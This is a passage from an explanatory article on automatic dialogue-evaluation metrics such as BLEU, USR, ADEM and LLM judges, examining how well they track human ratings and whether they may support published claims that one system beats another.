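# Automatic dialogue metrics: using them to select and tune models, and using human evaluation to support claims of superiority

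## What automatic dialogue metrics measure

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person, such as a customer-service chatbot, a voice assistant or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Here, "system" includes the underlying model, the prompt that instructs it and the settings under which it produces text. Developers need to know whether a change has made a system's replies better. They can ask people to rate the replies, but this is slow and expensive, and a team may want to compare dozens of versions in a week. So researchers also use automatic metrics, which are procedures that score a system's output with no human rating at the time of scoring.

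A common rule is that automatic metrics may guide development decisions, such as which saved version of a model to keep or which prompt to use, but a published claim that one system is better than another needs human evaluation. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) states this rule for its own metric. Whether the rule is sound depends first on what the scores measure, which varies greatly between metrics.

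### One context, many good replies

A metric that counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer can give a reasonable reply a score of zero. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. Two possible replies to John are "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active" and "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both would be natural in conversation, but they mean opposite things and have no words in common. If the first is the reference answer, the second scores zero.

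Metrics that count shared words came to dialogue research from machine translation, where they make more sense. A source sentence determines what its translation must say, so two good translations usually share many words. *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I like cheese". Its Japanese translations are similar to one another, but in conversation it can lead to "Me too" or any number of unrelated replies.

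A dialogue context can have many acceptable replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reply "Was anything stolen?" scores lower because the stored answer is "When was the break-in?". A bland "I don't know" can score higher than it deserves because its words are common. Collecting several stored answers per context helps, but nobody can write down all the acceptable ones.

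Whether a reply is appropriate also depends on the context. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) changes the question in the movie example to whether the other person has heard of any good movies recently. The reply about the Turing film still works after this change, but the one about doing something active doesn't. A score based only on the two replies cannot reflect that difference.

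### How the metrics compute a score

The oldest family counts shared words. Its members are reference-based: they compare a response with one or more human-written responses, known as references. F1 takes the share of the response's words that appear in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's words that appear in the response (recall), and combines them as a harmonic mean. BLEU, from machine translation, also counts runs of consecutive words:

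$$\text{BLEU-}N = b\,\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\beta_n \log P_n\Big)$$

Here $P_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word runs that occur in the reference, the weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal, and $b$ is a penalty for short responses. $N$ is usually 4. Most good conversational replies share no four-word run with the reference, which makes the product zero unless the software adds a small smoothing constant. ROUGE-L, another common metric, is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

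*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) shows that a reply can contradict the reference and still score highly on F1 and BLEU. If the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year" and the reply only changes "Yes" to "No", eight of the nine words still match, so F1 is 88.9 out of 100 and BLEU is 89.3. Mehri and Eskenazi used a fixed string of the ten most common tokens in a dialogue corpus (a full stop, "i", "the" and so on) as the answer to everything. It got an F1 of 25.6, which was 3.6 points higher than the score of a neural network trained on the corpus.

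Embedding metrics represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, with words used in similar contexts close together. The simplest version averages the vectors in each text and measures the angle between the two averages. The later BERTScore matches each word with the closest word in the other text, using vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. A reply that says "film" can therefore get credit when the reference says "movie". But these metrics still compare the reply with one reference, and a reply can be close to it in topic without being a suitable response. Liu and colleagues found a case where a person had just said they felt sadder than ever, and the metrics gave a high score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you". They suspect this is because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", which appears in the reference.

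Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a human-written reply, word by word. For a reply of $n$ words it is $\exp(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(w_i))$, and lower is better. The model doesn't generate a reply of its own, so perplexity can't score individual responses. It also can't be computed for systems that pick replies from a stored list. Liu and colleagues left it out of their comparison for both reasons.

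Lowe and colleagues tried learning the score from people. Their metric, ADEM, is a neural network that turns the context, the reference and the system's response into vectors $c$, $g$ and $x$, and then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\langle c, Mx\rangle + \langle g, Nx\rangle - \alpha\Big)$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first term is larger when the reply fits the context, and the second is larger when the reply is close to the reference; $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only rescale the result to the raters' range of 1 to 5. Crowd workers rated 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, one rating each. Training on 2,872 of these adjusted the matrices $M$ and $N$ to bring the scores as close as possible to the ratings.

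Reference-free metrics do not use a stored answer. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines them as functions of the context and the response alone. There are many ways to build one. FED, for instance, uses a language model to compute how likely each of several prewritten follow-up remarks is to be the next turn.

The newest family of metrics is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate a response or choose between two. It is also usually reference-free. The prompt that Zhang and Traum print contains the speaker's persona (a few invented facts such as "i have a big library at home"), the conversation so far and three candidate replies. The judge has to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for "overall response quality", which the prompt does not define, and then rank the three.

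### USR, step by step

USR stands for "unsupervised and reference-free". It is a good metric to examine part by part because each part has a stated purpose and Mehri and Eskenazi published the human ratings along with it.

The first part of USR estimates whether a response is natural and understandable English. It uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words, after further training on the dialogues of the corpus in question. USR places the response after its context, blanks out one word of the response at a time, and adds up the log probabilities that RoBERTa assigns to the original words. For "Me too", RoBERTa predicts "Me" with "too" visible, then "too" with "Me" visible. Because every term in the sum is negative or zero, longer responses tend to score lower regardless of their quality.

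The second piece estimates whether the response belongs to its conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi trained the same model further on contexts paired with either the response that really followed or a random one from elsewhere. The score is the probability the model assigns to the response being the real one. This training requires only existing conversations, without ratings. One version uses the dialogue history and a fact that the speaker was supposed to use, while the other uses only the fact, to check whether the response draws on it. Mehri and Eskenazi also expected the retrieval score to mark down dull replies such as "I don't know", because they appear about as often among the random responses as among the real ones, which should keep their scores near 0.5.

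The third piece turns these scores into a single number. Human annotators had rated each response on five specific qualities and on overall quality. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the other five, and its predictions ranked the responses in almost the same order as the real overall ratings (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is identical order). USR then applies that regression to automatic scores instead of human ratings, using whichever of the scores above does best for each quality.

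USR's component metrics are unsupervised, but its combined score is not fully unsupervised because the weights come from human ratings. The 0.97 shows that people's overall impressions follow from their own answers to five questions. It is weak evidence for USR itself, because the automatic estimates of those answers are much noisier.

### The ratings behind USR

The ratings cover two collections of conversations between people. In Topical-Chat, the speakers discuss interesting facts, and in PersonaChat, each speaker plays an assigned persona. Mehri and Eskenazi drew 60 contexts from each. They gathered six responses for every Topical-Chat context: four from one neural network using four different settings for choosing words, the original reply, and a new reply written by a person for the study. For PersonaChat, they used three different models in place of the four settings. This gave 360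 responses for Topical-Chat and 300 for PersonaChat.

Six dialogue researchers rated the responses, with three rating each one. They judged whether it was understandable, natural, a valid continuation, interesting and informed by the given fact, and then rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Mehri and Eskenazi chose colleagues over crowd workers because the instructions were long and they wanted a trial round followed by a discussion, after which they revised the questions. This care led to fairly high agreement, with pairs of raters correlating at 0.72 on overall quality for Topical-Chat and 0.66 for PersonaChat.

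Even so, separate regressions for each rater showed that some put most weight on naturalness and others on the use of knowledge. "Overall quality" in this dataset therefore means quality as this panel of raters judged it. The panel also preferred the newly written human replies (average 4.80 on Topical-Chat) to the replies from the original conversations (4.25), which is a problem for any metric that uses the original reply as the correct answer.

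### Turn-level and system-level correlation

Researchers evaluate a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same output. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the two rank orders. The choice between them usually matters less than whether each point represents, for example, a single response or a system's average.

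Turn-level correlation measures how closely metric scores follow human ratings across single responses, with one data point per response. System-level correlation first averages each system's scores and ratings, giving one data point per system. The two correlations can differ widely, as in this invented example with three systems and three responses from each.

| System | Human ratings | Metric scores | Mean rating | Mean score |
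|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7, 2.7, 3.7 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.3, 3.3, 4.3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

Across the nine responses, the Spearman correlation is only 0.25. The metric gives its second-highest score to B's first response, which the raters scored second-lowest. But the metric's mistakes cancel out within each system, so its mean scores put the systems in the same order as the raters did, and the system-level correlation is 1. The metric would therefore be useful for choosing between A and C, but not for catching individual bad replies. However, three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that produced random numbers would match the raters' order a sixth of the time.

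Real data show the same gap. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test for coding assistants that talk with their users, includes an LLM judge that rates how coherent a whole dialogue is. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters on single dialogues (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but it correctly ordered 84.3% of the system pairs on which the human ratings clearly differed.

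USR's Spearman correlation with overall quality on Topical-Chat is 0.42 at turn level and 1.0 at system level. On PersonaChat, the turn-level correlation is 0.47, although the abstract gives 0.48. The higher figure matches the correlation for the retrieval score alone; adding the other component made the metric very slightly worse.

### Word overlap against human raters

A study by Liu and colleagues turned many dialogue researchers against BLEU. They took 20 contexts from Twitter chat and 20 from Ubuntu technical-support chat, with five responses to each: a random utterance, the outputs of three systems, and a reply written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the responses from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues dropped two who agreed too little with the rest.

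Of the word-overlap scores, BLEU-2, which counts matching words and word pairs, correlated best with human ratings on Twitter. Its turn-level Spearman correlation was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. Averaged word embeddings had correlations of 0.23 on Twitter and −0.14 on Ubuntu. When Liu and colleagues randomly split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both corpora.

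This comparison holds the metrics to a slightly high standard. Each half averages the ratings of eleven or twelve people, which evens out individual differences, and two individual raters wouldn't agree that closely (the median kappa between raters was about 0.55). But the Twitter figure probably overstates BLEU's correlation with human ratings. It rests on 100 responses, and it fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, which shouldn't matter if BLEU measures meaning. Lowe and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.04 between BLEU-2 and human ratings on their 4,104 Twitter replies.

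On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. Yeh and colleagues later ran ADEM on the Topical-Chat ratings from USR and found a turn-level correlation of −0.06, so what it had learned from Twitter did not carry over. Its system-level correlation on the same data was 0.70, but that figure is based on only five sources of responses and is not statistically significant.

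### What LLM judges have changed

At least in some settings, LLM judges agree with human raters much better than word-overlap metrics do, and come closer to the level of agreement between two people. Zhang and Traum had two people and two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate replies in 20 PersonaChat-style dialogues. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.44 on average. Correlations between a person's ratings and a model's ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, while those between a person's ratings and BLEU, ROUGE-L or F1 ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The study was small, and one of the human raters was an author, but such a large gap between the LLM judges and the word-overlap metrics is unlikely to be due to chance.

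Stronger models do better still. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models, Claude Opus-5 judged transcripts and matched the majority verdict of five human experts in 89.3% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another 77–88% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance relative to the experts, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's. *HEART* (2026), which covers emotional-support conversations, reports 78.7% agreement between people and models, compared with 79.5% among people. Where the human annotators had no clear consensus, agreement with the models dropped to 61.3%, and the models tended to prefer warm but generic replies.

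Other LLM judges agree less closely with human ratings. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested earlier models on USR's own ratings. GPT-4o averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.26 on the graded Topical-Chat questions and 0.22 on PersonaChat. A single human rater would reach about 0.56 and 0.61 against the pooled ratings. Model size also matters. The competition described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. No team beat the organisers' baseline, Llama-3-8B with a simple prompt, which averaged only 0.17 over ten qualities of whole conversations and reached 0.38 on overall quality.

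Some of the poor results for LLM judges reflect the labels they were compared with more than the quality of the judges. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that LLM judges correlated with human labels at only 0.23 to 0.40, against 0.58 for plain embedding similarity, and concluded that such judges are weak evaluators of long conversations. But the labels recorded how closely a reply matched the content of one written by a professional script writer. Embedding similarity measures almost exactly that, and the judges never saw the script writer's reply.

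## Deciding which questions a metric may settle

In their paper on USR, Mehri and Eskenazi say that researchers should use the metric alongside human evaluation. Researchers can use it to select models and tune hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust by itself, but it "should not be used to claim superior performance over another method". The only reason Mehri and Eskenazi give for this limit is that they built USR to help people develop and tune dialogue models.

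The rule allows researchers to use automatic metrics to select and tune models, but not to support claims of superiority. Either part could be wrong on its own, since a metric may be too poor even for tuning, or good enough to support a claim. Earlier researchers also differed slightly on which uses they considered acceptable.

### How the rule took shape

The idea goes back to *BLEU* (2002), in which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the metric and called it an "understudy" that would stand in for human judges when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations. Human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, and developers who changed their systems daily needed to weed out bad ideas sooner. The team tested BLEU on three commercial translation programs and two human translators. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of one group of ten judges and at 0.96 with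 those of another. Given these results, they saw little reason to prohibit any use of the metric and didn't propose doing so.

Four years later, conference papers routinely claimed better translations because of higher BLEU scores. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn objected to this in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) and gave a counterexample from a 2005 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. The Arabic-to-English entry that human judges rated highest came only sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to BLEU. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved across all seven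 entries, and 87% when the human-edited entry was excluded.

Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to a single system, setting its parameters and comparing systems that work in similar ways. They considered it unsuitable for comparing very different systems, or for detecting improvements that it models badly or that rarely come up in the test texts. Mehri and Eskenazi's USR rule depends on what the researcher does with the result rather than on what is being compared. A published comparison of two similar statistical systems would therefore be acceptable under the 2006 BLEU standard but not under the 2020 USR rule.

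*A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) points out that researchers cannot run a user experiment for every combination of settings. Ideally, they would score the candidates with an automatic metric and turn to human evaluation "once the best model has been chosen with reasonable confidence".

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compared BLEU to a substitute measure in medicine. Someone testing an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer, provided earlier studies have shown that the amount of virus predicts survival. To see whether BLEU met that standard, Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. The correlations varied widely even for a single task. For German-to-English news translation, the correlation was 0.12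 in one year's competition and 0.90 in another's, so a researcher could not know in advance how far to trust BLEU in a new comparison. Reiter concluded that developers of translation systems could use BLEU to diagnose problems, but that it should not be the main evidence in a paper. Reiter found no support for using BLEU outside translation, so the review does not justify using it in dialogue, even for diagnosis.

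Most dialogue researchers were already following the prohibition when Mehri and Eskenazi wrote. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) surveys 20 recent papers on open-domain systems, which can chat about any topic. Fourteen of them reported BLEU, but all except two also included a human evaluation. The field lacked a good metric for the development work that comes before human evaluation.

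It is unclear whether the prohibition was meant to be permanent. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) summarises a meeting of specialists organised by Mehri, Eskenazi and a colleague. One passage stresses that research on metrics aims to supplement human evaluation, not replace it. A later passage says the goal of the same research is to develop "a suitable alternative to human evaluation". These aims are hard to reconcile, and today's disagreement about LLM judges is largely about which one to take seriously.

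### Mistakes that a later test can catch

Probably the best argument for treating the two uses differently is that a final human evaluation can keep a bad tuning decision from leading to a false claim of superiority. Suppose a metric leads a team to keep version 7 of its system when version 4 was better, and human raters then compare version 7 with a rival's system. If version 7 wins, the claim that it is better than the rival is justified, however the team chose it; if it loses, the team has no claim to make. The mistake still leaves the team with a weaker system than it could have had.

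However, the final human test covers only the version that reaches the raters. If a metric consistently undervalues some kind of improvement, the team will discard that improvement every time, and the test won't reveal the loss. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that this had happened in machine translation, where some researchers had tried to make systems identify the intended sense of ambiguous words or use grammatical information, and had seen no gain in BLEU. They suggested re-evaluating such work with human raters.

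The argument also assumes that a human evaluation takes place, and in two of the 20 papers in the 2020 survey it didn't.

### Errors that cancel out

Another reason is that versions of one system tend to share faults, so a metric's errors should affect them equally. Papineni and colleagues made an early form of this argument in a footnote. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if all the references have "economy of East Asia". But BLEU scores every system the same way, so they expected such effects to cancel out when systems are compared.

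Suppose that a metric's average score for system A is $q_A + b_A$, where $q_A$ is the system's real quality and $b_A$ is the metric's average error on that system. The difference between the scores of A and B is then

$$(q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

The second bracket is zero when the two errors are equal, however large they are. Otherwise the metric has a system-dependent error, which can reverse the order of the systems. Two versions of one system usually resemble each other in vocabulary, style and length, so their errors should be closer than those of two unrelated systems. The NIST results fit this explanation.

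But two versions can also differ in the very quality that the metric misjudges. A prompt that tells a system to be thorough will make its replies longer, and some LLM judges overrate length. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded answer better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. A team that used GPT-3.5 or Claude-v1 to choose between a brief prompt and a thorough one could easily have made the wrong choice, even though both prompts ran on the same model.

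Similar versions also tend to be similar in quality, which makes the first bracket small too. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges, including GPT-4, to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Some of these pairs were too close for people to separate either, but tuning often involves such comparisons. Averaging over many replies reduces this kind of random noise.

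Differences between systems can be small. In the validation of USR on Topical-Chat, the four settings of the same network had average human ratings of 2.76, 2.40, 2.39 and 2.29 out of 5. USR had a perfect system-level correlation with these ratings, so it ranked even the settings at 2.40 and 2.39 in the same order. But 60 replies per setting, with three ratings each, can't establish a difference of 0.01, so USR's agreement on that pair was luck.

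Competing teams' systems can also share faults. The six similar NIST entries came from competitors, and BLEU ranked them fairly well. Two teams that adapt the same open model may produce systems more alike than one team's old and new products. The argument that errors cancel therefore supports the distinction Callison-Burch and colleagues made between similar and different systems, but only partly supports one between tuning and publishing.

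### The number of scores that tuning needs

Tuning also requires far more scores than people can provide. If a team wants to try five values for each of three settings, it has 125 versions to compare. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 short stories. At that price, having one person rate 200 outputs from each version would cost $17,500. Chiang and Lee's best model-based evaluation cost less than $5 per 200 stories, so rating all the versions that way would cost under $625. The model-based evaluation took a few hours, while recruiting teachers and collecting their ratings took more than a week. Chat replies are shorter than stories and should cost less to rate, but the ratio of human to model costs would probably be similar.

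A published claim usually concerns only a few systems. Under the same assumptions, rating two of them would cost $280 per rater, which most research groups can afford.

Yet the expense of human ratings doesn't show that a metric can replace them. BLEU costs even less to run, and Reiter found no evidence that it works for dialogue. Mehri and Eskenazi themselves warned that optimising a system for a metric that correlates poorly with human ratings can lead to disappointing scores in the final human evaluation. Expense also stops being a reason to avoid human ratings once the team has narrowed its options to two or three prompts, because people can then rate all of them.

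### Claims that readers cannot undo

A team can replace a badly chosen checkpoint, but readers of a paper can't easily correct a false claim in it. LAPDOG, published in 2023, is a dialogue system that retrieves short stories to add detail to a speaker's persona. Its developers used F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L in training, and reported that it beat a baseline without stories on the same metrics. Zhang and Traum reproduced those gains, but also found that the code dropped some conversation turns and assigned others to the wrong speaker, so they retrained both systems on intact conversations.

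The two human raters now gave the baseline an average of 2.83 out of 5 and LAPDOG 2.45, while the two LLM judges gave them 2.60 and 2.40. Neither gap was statistically significant over 20 dialogues, so Zhang and Traum did not show that the stories did harm. But they found no sign of the advantage that the original scores had suggested, and they had to retrain two models to find this out. The damaged data partly explained that apparent advantage. On the intact conversations, BLEU and ROUGE-L also favoured the baseline, and only F1 still favoured LAPDOG.

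Human evaluations can also be hard to check. Chiang and Lee point out that researchers can rarely hire the same raters again, and that people who have already seen the task may rate differently. Anyone can rerun an LLM judge if the researchers publish the outputs, the model version and the settings, at least until the provider withdraws the model. A claim based on thousands of published LLM judgments may therefore be easier to correct than one based on two volunteers' ratings of 20 dialogues.

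Some unpublished decisions are also hard to reverse. If a company releases a chatbot that gives bad advice, customers may already have acted on the advice by the time the company withdraws the chatbot. Whether a metric may settle a question depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it afterwards. Publication is a good but imperfect indicator of this.

### The case for replacing human raters

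Mehri and Eskenazi wrote the rule for a metric with a turn-level correlation of 0.42. Researchers could reasonably doubt that the rule should apply to LLM judges that agree with people as closely as people agree with one another.

Chiang and Lee made an early case for such judges. They gave several language models and three English teachers the same instructions for rating 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. The teachers rated the people's stories higher, and so did the two strongest models, ChatGPT and the related text-davinci-003. Crowd workers in an earlier study had failed to tell the two kinds of story apart. This is a problem for the rule, because a paper could satisfy it by relying on those crowd workers but not by relying on a model that did better.

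However, the gap between people and GPT-2 was large. On individual stories, text-davinci-003 agreed much less with the teachers, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.12 and 0.43. Chiang and Lee took a position close to Mehri and Eskenazi's, recommending LLM evaluation during development and human evaluation before deployment.

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Some votes came from experts reading answers to 80 two-part questions. Others came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people less often when the two models were closer in quality, which is when a claim of superiority is most open to doubt.

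Later studies have found similar results on other tasks. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and three LLM judges checked answers to 101 professional tasks against lists of criteria. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each averaged 0.60 with the experts and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Half passed the study's tests for human-level agreement. The 2026 studies of spoken dialogue and emotional support discussed earlier also found agreement close to the human level.

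If a judge agrees with each human rater as well as another person would, replacing one of three raters with it should hardly worsen the panel's ratings. The judge can also score thousands of conversations, while a panel might score a few dozen, and the larger sample reduces the effect of chance. It can score each conversation independently, whereas Chiang and Lee's teachers said they needed time to calibrate their ratings. On this view, reviewers who insist on human evaluation are asking for a smaller, noisier and less repeatable measurement of the same thing.

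### What would have to hold to overturn the rule

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that both methods measure the same thing. An agreement rate shows how often a judge errs, but not which systems those errors affect. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, an LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted, often because it was correct but short on detail. This happened with 10.8% of all answers, while the judge accepted only 0.9% that people had rejected. As a result, the judge rated 62.1% of the answers correct, compared with 72.0% for the human raters.

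This can change a ranking only if the judge is harsher on some systems than on others. In an invented example, system A gives brief answers and system B gives full ones. People find 74% of A's answers correct and 70% of B's. The judge wrongly rejects 11% of all A's answers for lack of detail and only 4% of B's, and makes no other errors. It therefore scores A at 63% and B at 66%. The judge agrees with people on 92.5% of the answers but ranks the systems in the wrong order, and scoring more answers would only make that order look more certain.

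Human raters also have biases, but when several people rate the same replies, their individual biases partly cancel out, while a single scoring model's biases recur in every score. If most users share a bias, such as a preference for detail, satisfying it arguably makes a reply better for them.

Many of the high agreement figures also come from tasks that are easier to judge than open conversation. The judges in the study by Han and colleagues had a correct answer to compare with, and those for *PRBench* had a list of criteria. *GuessArena* (2025), a benchmark built around a guessing game, reports that GPT-4o matched human labels in 92.3% of 1,200 cases and that the other judges all exceeded 86%. These figures don't support the paper's inference that the choice of judge has little effect on the results, because a few points of disagreement can exceed the gap between two systems, so changing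 the judge can change the ranking.

To overturn the rule, supporters of LLM judges would need to show that, for the kinds of systems under comparison, the difference in the judge's errors ($b_A - b_B$ above) is reliably smaller than the difference in quality that researchers want to claim. This would have to hold for new systems, not only those in the validation study, and the developers must not have tuned their systems to the same judge or a similar one. The human ratings used for validation would also have to measure what the claim is about. Reiter found that none of the 34 papers had compared BLEU with the experience of real users. Only one had compared systems' BLEU scores with success at a task, and the correlations were low or negative.

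The condition about new systems is the hardest to meet. If a team checks a judge by having people rate both of the systems it wants to compare, it has already done the human evaluation that the rule requires. The rule becomes unnecessary only if earlier validation studies justify trusting the judge on two systems that nobody has rated. Reiter accepted this possibility even for BLEU, and suggested finding out where BLEU could be trusted by using companies' A/B tests, in which different users of a live service get different systems.

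The agreement studies described above don't provide that evidence, because they mostly measure agreement on individual answers. The judge of coding-assistant dialogues described earlier comes closer, but it misordered almost one in six pairs of systems, even among pairs that people had clearly distinguished. For now, the prohibition seems right for close comparisons between different kinds of system, but it is harder to defend for large differences between similar systems, where a good judge is unlikely to pick the wrong winner.

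### Sorting typical cases

The rule doesn't clearly cover some common decisions. An ablation, for example, removes one part of a system to see whether that part was useful. A metric is often adequate for this because the versions are nearly identical, but an ablation in a published paper also supports a claim that one version is better than another. If that claim is the paper's main contribution, it needs human ratings.

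Leaderboards are harder to reconcile with the rule. Mehri and colleagues recommended leaderboards and competitions as a way to get researchers to adopt new metrics, citing a dialogue challenge that used USR and FED for evaluation. But ranking different teams' systems means claiming that some are better than others, and Mehri and Eskenazi had said USR should not be used to support such claims. In the NIST competition, the judges' favourite system would have placed sixth if BLEU alone had decided the ranking. A release decision may involve no published claim, but it affects users directly.

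| Decision | What a validated metric can settle | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint choice | Which version to keep, since the candidates are numerous and similar | Rate the final version before the team makes any claim about it |
| Prompt choice | Which few prompts to keep from a long list | Compare the finalists, especially if their replies differ in length or tone |
| Ablation | Whether a minor part is worth keeping | Rate both versions if the part is the paper's main contribution |
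| Comparison with a rival's system | Nothing alone; the scores are supporting evidence | Rate both systems' output under the same conditions |
| Leaderboard entry | The entry's rank on that metric | Rate the leading entries, and some lower ones of unusual design, before anyone calls one the best |
| Release decision | Whether to stop a release because scores have dropped sharply | Try the system before release, followed where possible by an A/B test |

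## Checking a metric against human ratings

The table above assumes that someone has already validated the metric. In a validation study, researchers have a panel of raters judge outputs from the systems they want to compare, and measure how well the raters agree. They then score the same outputs with the metric and calculate how closely the scores follow the ratings, across single responses and across whole systems. Most published studies do something like this, but their figures are often weaker evidence than they look.

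### Drawing the outputs

The outputs should come from the systems and settings that the metric will later rank. For *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) wanted an LLM judge to compare twelve coding assistants, built by running each of four language models in three agent programs. They therefore collected human ratings of 30 dialogues from each assistant.

When Mehri and Eskenazi validated USR, they aimed to produce responses of varying quality, not to build the best models. Large differences in quality make a correlation easier to detect, but that correlation is weak evidence of how the metric would rank two good systems.

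Researchers should also test all the systems on the same contexts. Otherwise one system may get lower ratings only because its conversations were harder. In live conversations the contexts diverge after the first reply, but researchers can at least keep the opening the same. King and Flanigan start each task with the same request for every system, and a language model then plays the user.

Finally, a metric should be tested on ratings that weren't used to develop it. Mehri and Eskenazi tested USR on the same ratings they had used to choose its component scores and set its weights. USR has few adjustable parts, so this probably inflated its results only slightly. The risk of inflated results is greater with an LLM judge whose prompt has been rewritten twenty times to fit one set of ratings.

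### Choosing the raters

An LLM judge's agreement "with humans" can depend on which humans gave the ratings, though papers often report it as though any group would produce the same figure. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate them too. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, but with the crowd workers' average at only 0.03 to 0.07.

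A stronger judge would probably not have matched the crowd workers any better. Narayanan compared six versions of the model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd workers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average ratings matched the crowd workers' no better than the model's did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.

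Researchers usually guard against bad ratings by measuring how well the raters agree. If two raters correlate at $r$ on average, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

and the square root of $R_k$ is roughly the highest correlation that even a perfect metric could reach with the panel's average. For overall quality in USR's Topical-Chat ratings, $r$ is 0.72 and $k$ is 3. This gives a reliability of 0.88 and a ceiling of 0.94, so disagreement among the raters explains very little of USR's low turn-level correlation of 0.42.

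Both SummEval panels pass this check easily. For coherence, reliability is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. The crowd workers agreed with one another but were apparently judging something different from what the experts judged.

### The share of variance due to the system

Narayanan proposes a second check, which asks how much of the variation in the ratings depends on which system produced the output. The statistic is called eta squared:

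$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_s n_s(\bar r_s - \bar r)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the panel's rating of output $i$, $\bar r_s$ is the average rating of system $s$, $n_s$ is the number of its outputs, and $\bar r$ is the average of all the ratings. $\eta^2$ is 0 if every system has the same average, and 1 if the averages differ but each system's outputs all get the same rating. Random ratings would give about 0.009 for SummEval, because the averages of its 16 systems would still differ a little by chance.

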